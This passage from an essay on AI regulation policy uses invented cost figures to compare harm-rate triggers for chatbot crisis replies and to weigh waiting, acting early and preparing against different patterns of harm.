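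Data from one hospital is weak evidence, and the ban may have prevented some rare, severe attacks. But Parliament had regulated the kind of dog in the news, while most bites came from other kinds. A hurried AI law could make the same mistake by covering only the type of model or attack that caused the disaster. Slower laws can also regulate the wrong thing, as the Audio Home Recording Act did after years of argument. However, a government that has a bill before a disaster has had time to hear criticism of it.

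### A trigger based on a rate

Governments can avoid both rushing and waiting for a disaster by agreeing in advance on a rate of harm that will trigger a rule. The law has to specify what to measure, what level is too high and what the company must then do. All the numbers in the following example are assumptions.

Whenever a company releases a new version of its chatbot, outside clinicians grade a random sample of 5,000 crisis conversations from that version's first days. Normally, 8 percent of the replies are inadequate. If more than 9 percent are inadequate, the company has to go back to the previous version until it has fixed the new one.

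Suppose the regulator watches 50 chatbots, each with 600,000 crisis conversations a quarter, and all of them release new versions. Forty-eight are as safe as before. The other two now reply inadequately in 9.5 percent of these conversations, as in the earlier grading example, which adds 9,000 inadequate replies a quarter from each. Suppose also that going back to an old version costs a company $2 million, and that one inadequate reply in 14,200 leads to a death. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, as the US transport department does, the average inadequate reply does $1,000 of harm.

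Chance will push some good versions over the threshold and keep some bad ones under it. The averages per quarter are:

| Threshold | False alarms | Bad versions missed | Extra inadequate replies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 percent | 4.6 | 0.02 | 140 | $13.4 million |
| 9 percent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2,050 | $6.0 million |
| 10 percent | 0 | 1.8 | 16,000 | $16.4 million |
| No trigger | 0 | 2 | 18,000 | $18.0 million |

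The total includes $2 million for each alarm, correct or false. On these assumptions, 9 percent is the best of the three thresholds. But if inadequate replies were ten times as deadly, 8.5 percent would be better, and if they were a tenth as deadly, having no trigger would be cheapest. The regulator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how often inadequate replies lead to deaths, which nobody has measured.

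At the strictest threshold, repeating each failed test would cut false alarms from 4.6 a quarter to about 0.4, but bad versions would stay in use while clinicians graded the second sample.

The law should also compare every version with the same starting point. If it compared each version only with the one before, a chatbot could get worse by 0.4 percentage points every quarter and reach 9.6 percent within a year without triggering the rule, which requires a rise of a full point.

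This trigger would do nothing about a model that breaks into a government website. For rare, severe events, the trigger has to be something that precedes the harm, such as what a model can do in tests. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* suggests that policymakers may need to act on interim test results without waiting for a precise estimate of the risk.

### How the best policy depends on the pattern

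Another invented example compares the three policies over ten years. Strict rules cost $10 billion a year and are assumed, for now, to prevent all harm once they apply. Preparing costs $1 billion a year. After a disaster, a prepared government imposes strict rules at once, while one that has waited needs two years. A prepared government also detects dispersed harm after two years and has a 50% chance of five years' warning before an overwhelming disaster.

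| Pattern of harm | Wait | Act now | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm | $0 | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Dispersed harm of $20 billion a year | $200 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion |
| A $50 billion disaster every two years, starting at the end of year 4 | $140 billion | $100 billion | $120 billion |
| One $5 trillion disaster at the end of year 10 | $5,000 billion | $100 billion | $2,535 billion |

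If the first three patterns are equally likely and the fourth is impossible, preparing costs $87 billion on average, compared with $100 billion for acting now and $113 billion for waiting. Preparing isn't the cheapest policy in any row, but it is useful because governments don't know which pattern they face.

Once the chance of the overwhelming disaster exceeds about half a percent, however, acting now has the lowest expected loss. If prepared governments got their warning 90 percent of the time instead of half the time, preparing would remain the best choice until that chance reached almost 3 percent. People who expect a catastrophe without warning, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, therefore have good reason not to rely on triggers.

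The example has so far assumed that early rules work, but Collingridge's dilemma gives us reason to doubt that. Suppose early rules have a 50% chance of addressing the right problem and do nothing otherwise. Acting now then costs $200 billion in the second and third rows and $2,600 billion in the fourth, so preparing is cheaper than acting now in every row. People who agree about the pattern of harm can still disagree about when to act, because they trust early rules or early warnings to different degrees.

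Governments can also set different policies for different AI harms. They can wait for evidence before regulating small, reversible losses, such as fines from a tax chatbot's mistake. For chatbots with millions of users, they can write rules that take effect when the rate of harm passes a set level. They can require several layers of protection now from the few companies whose models might cause an irreversible disaster, and let a regulator update the details as it learns more.
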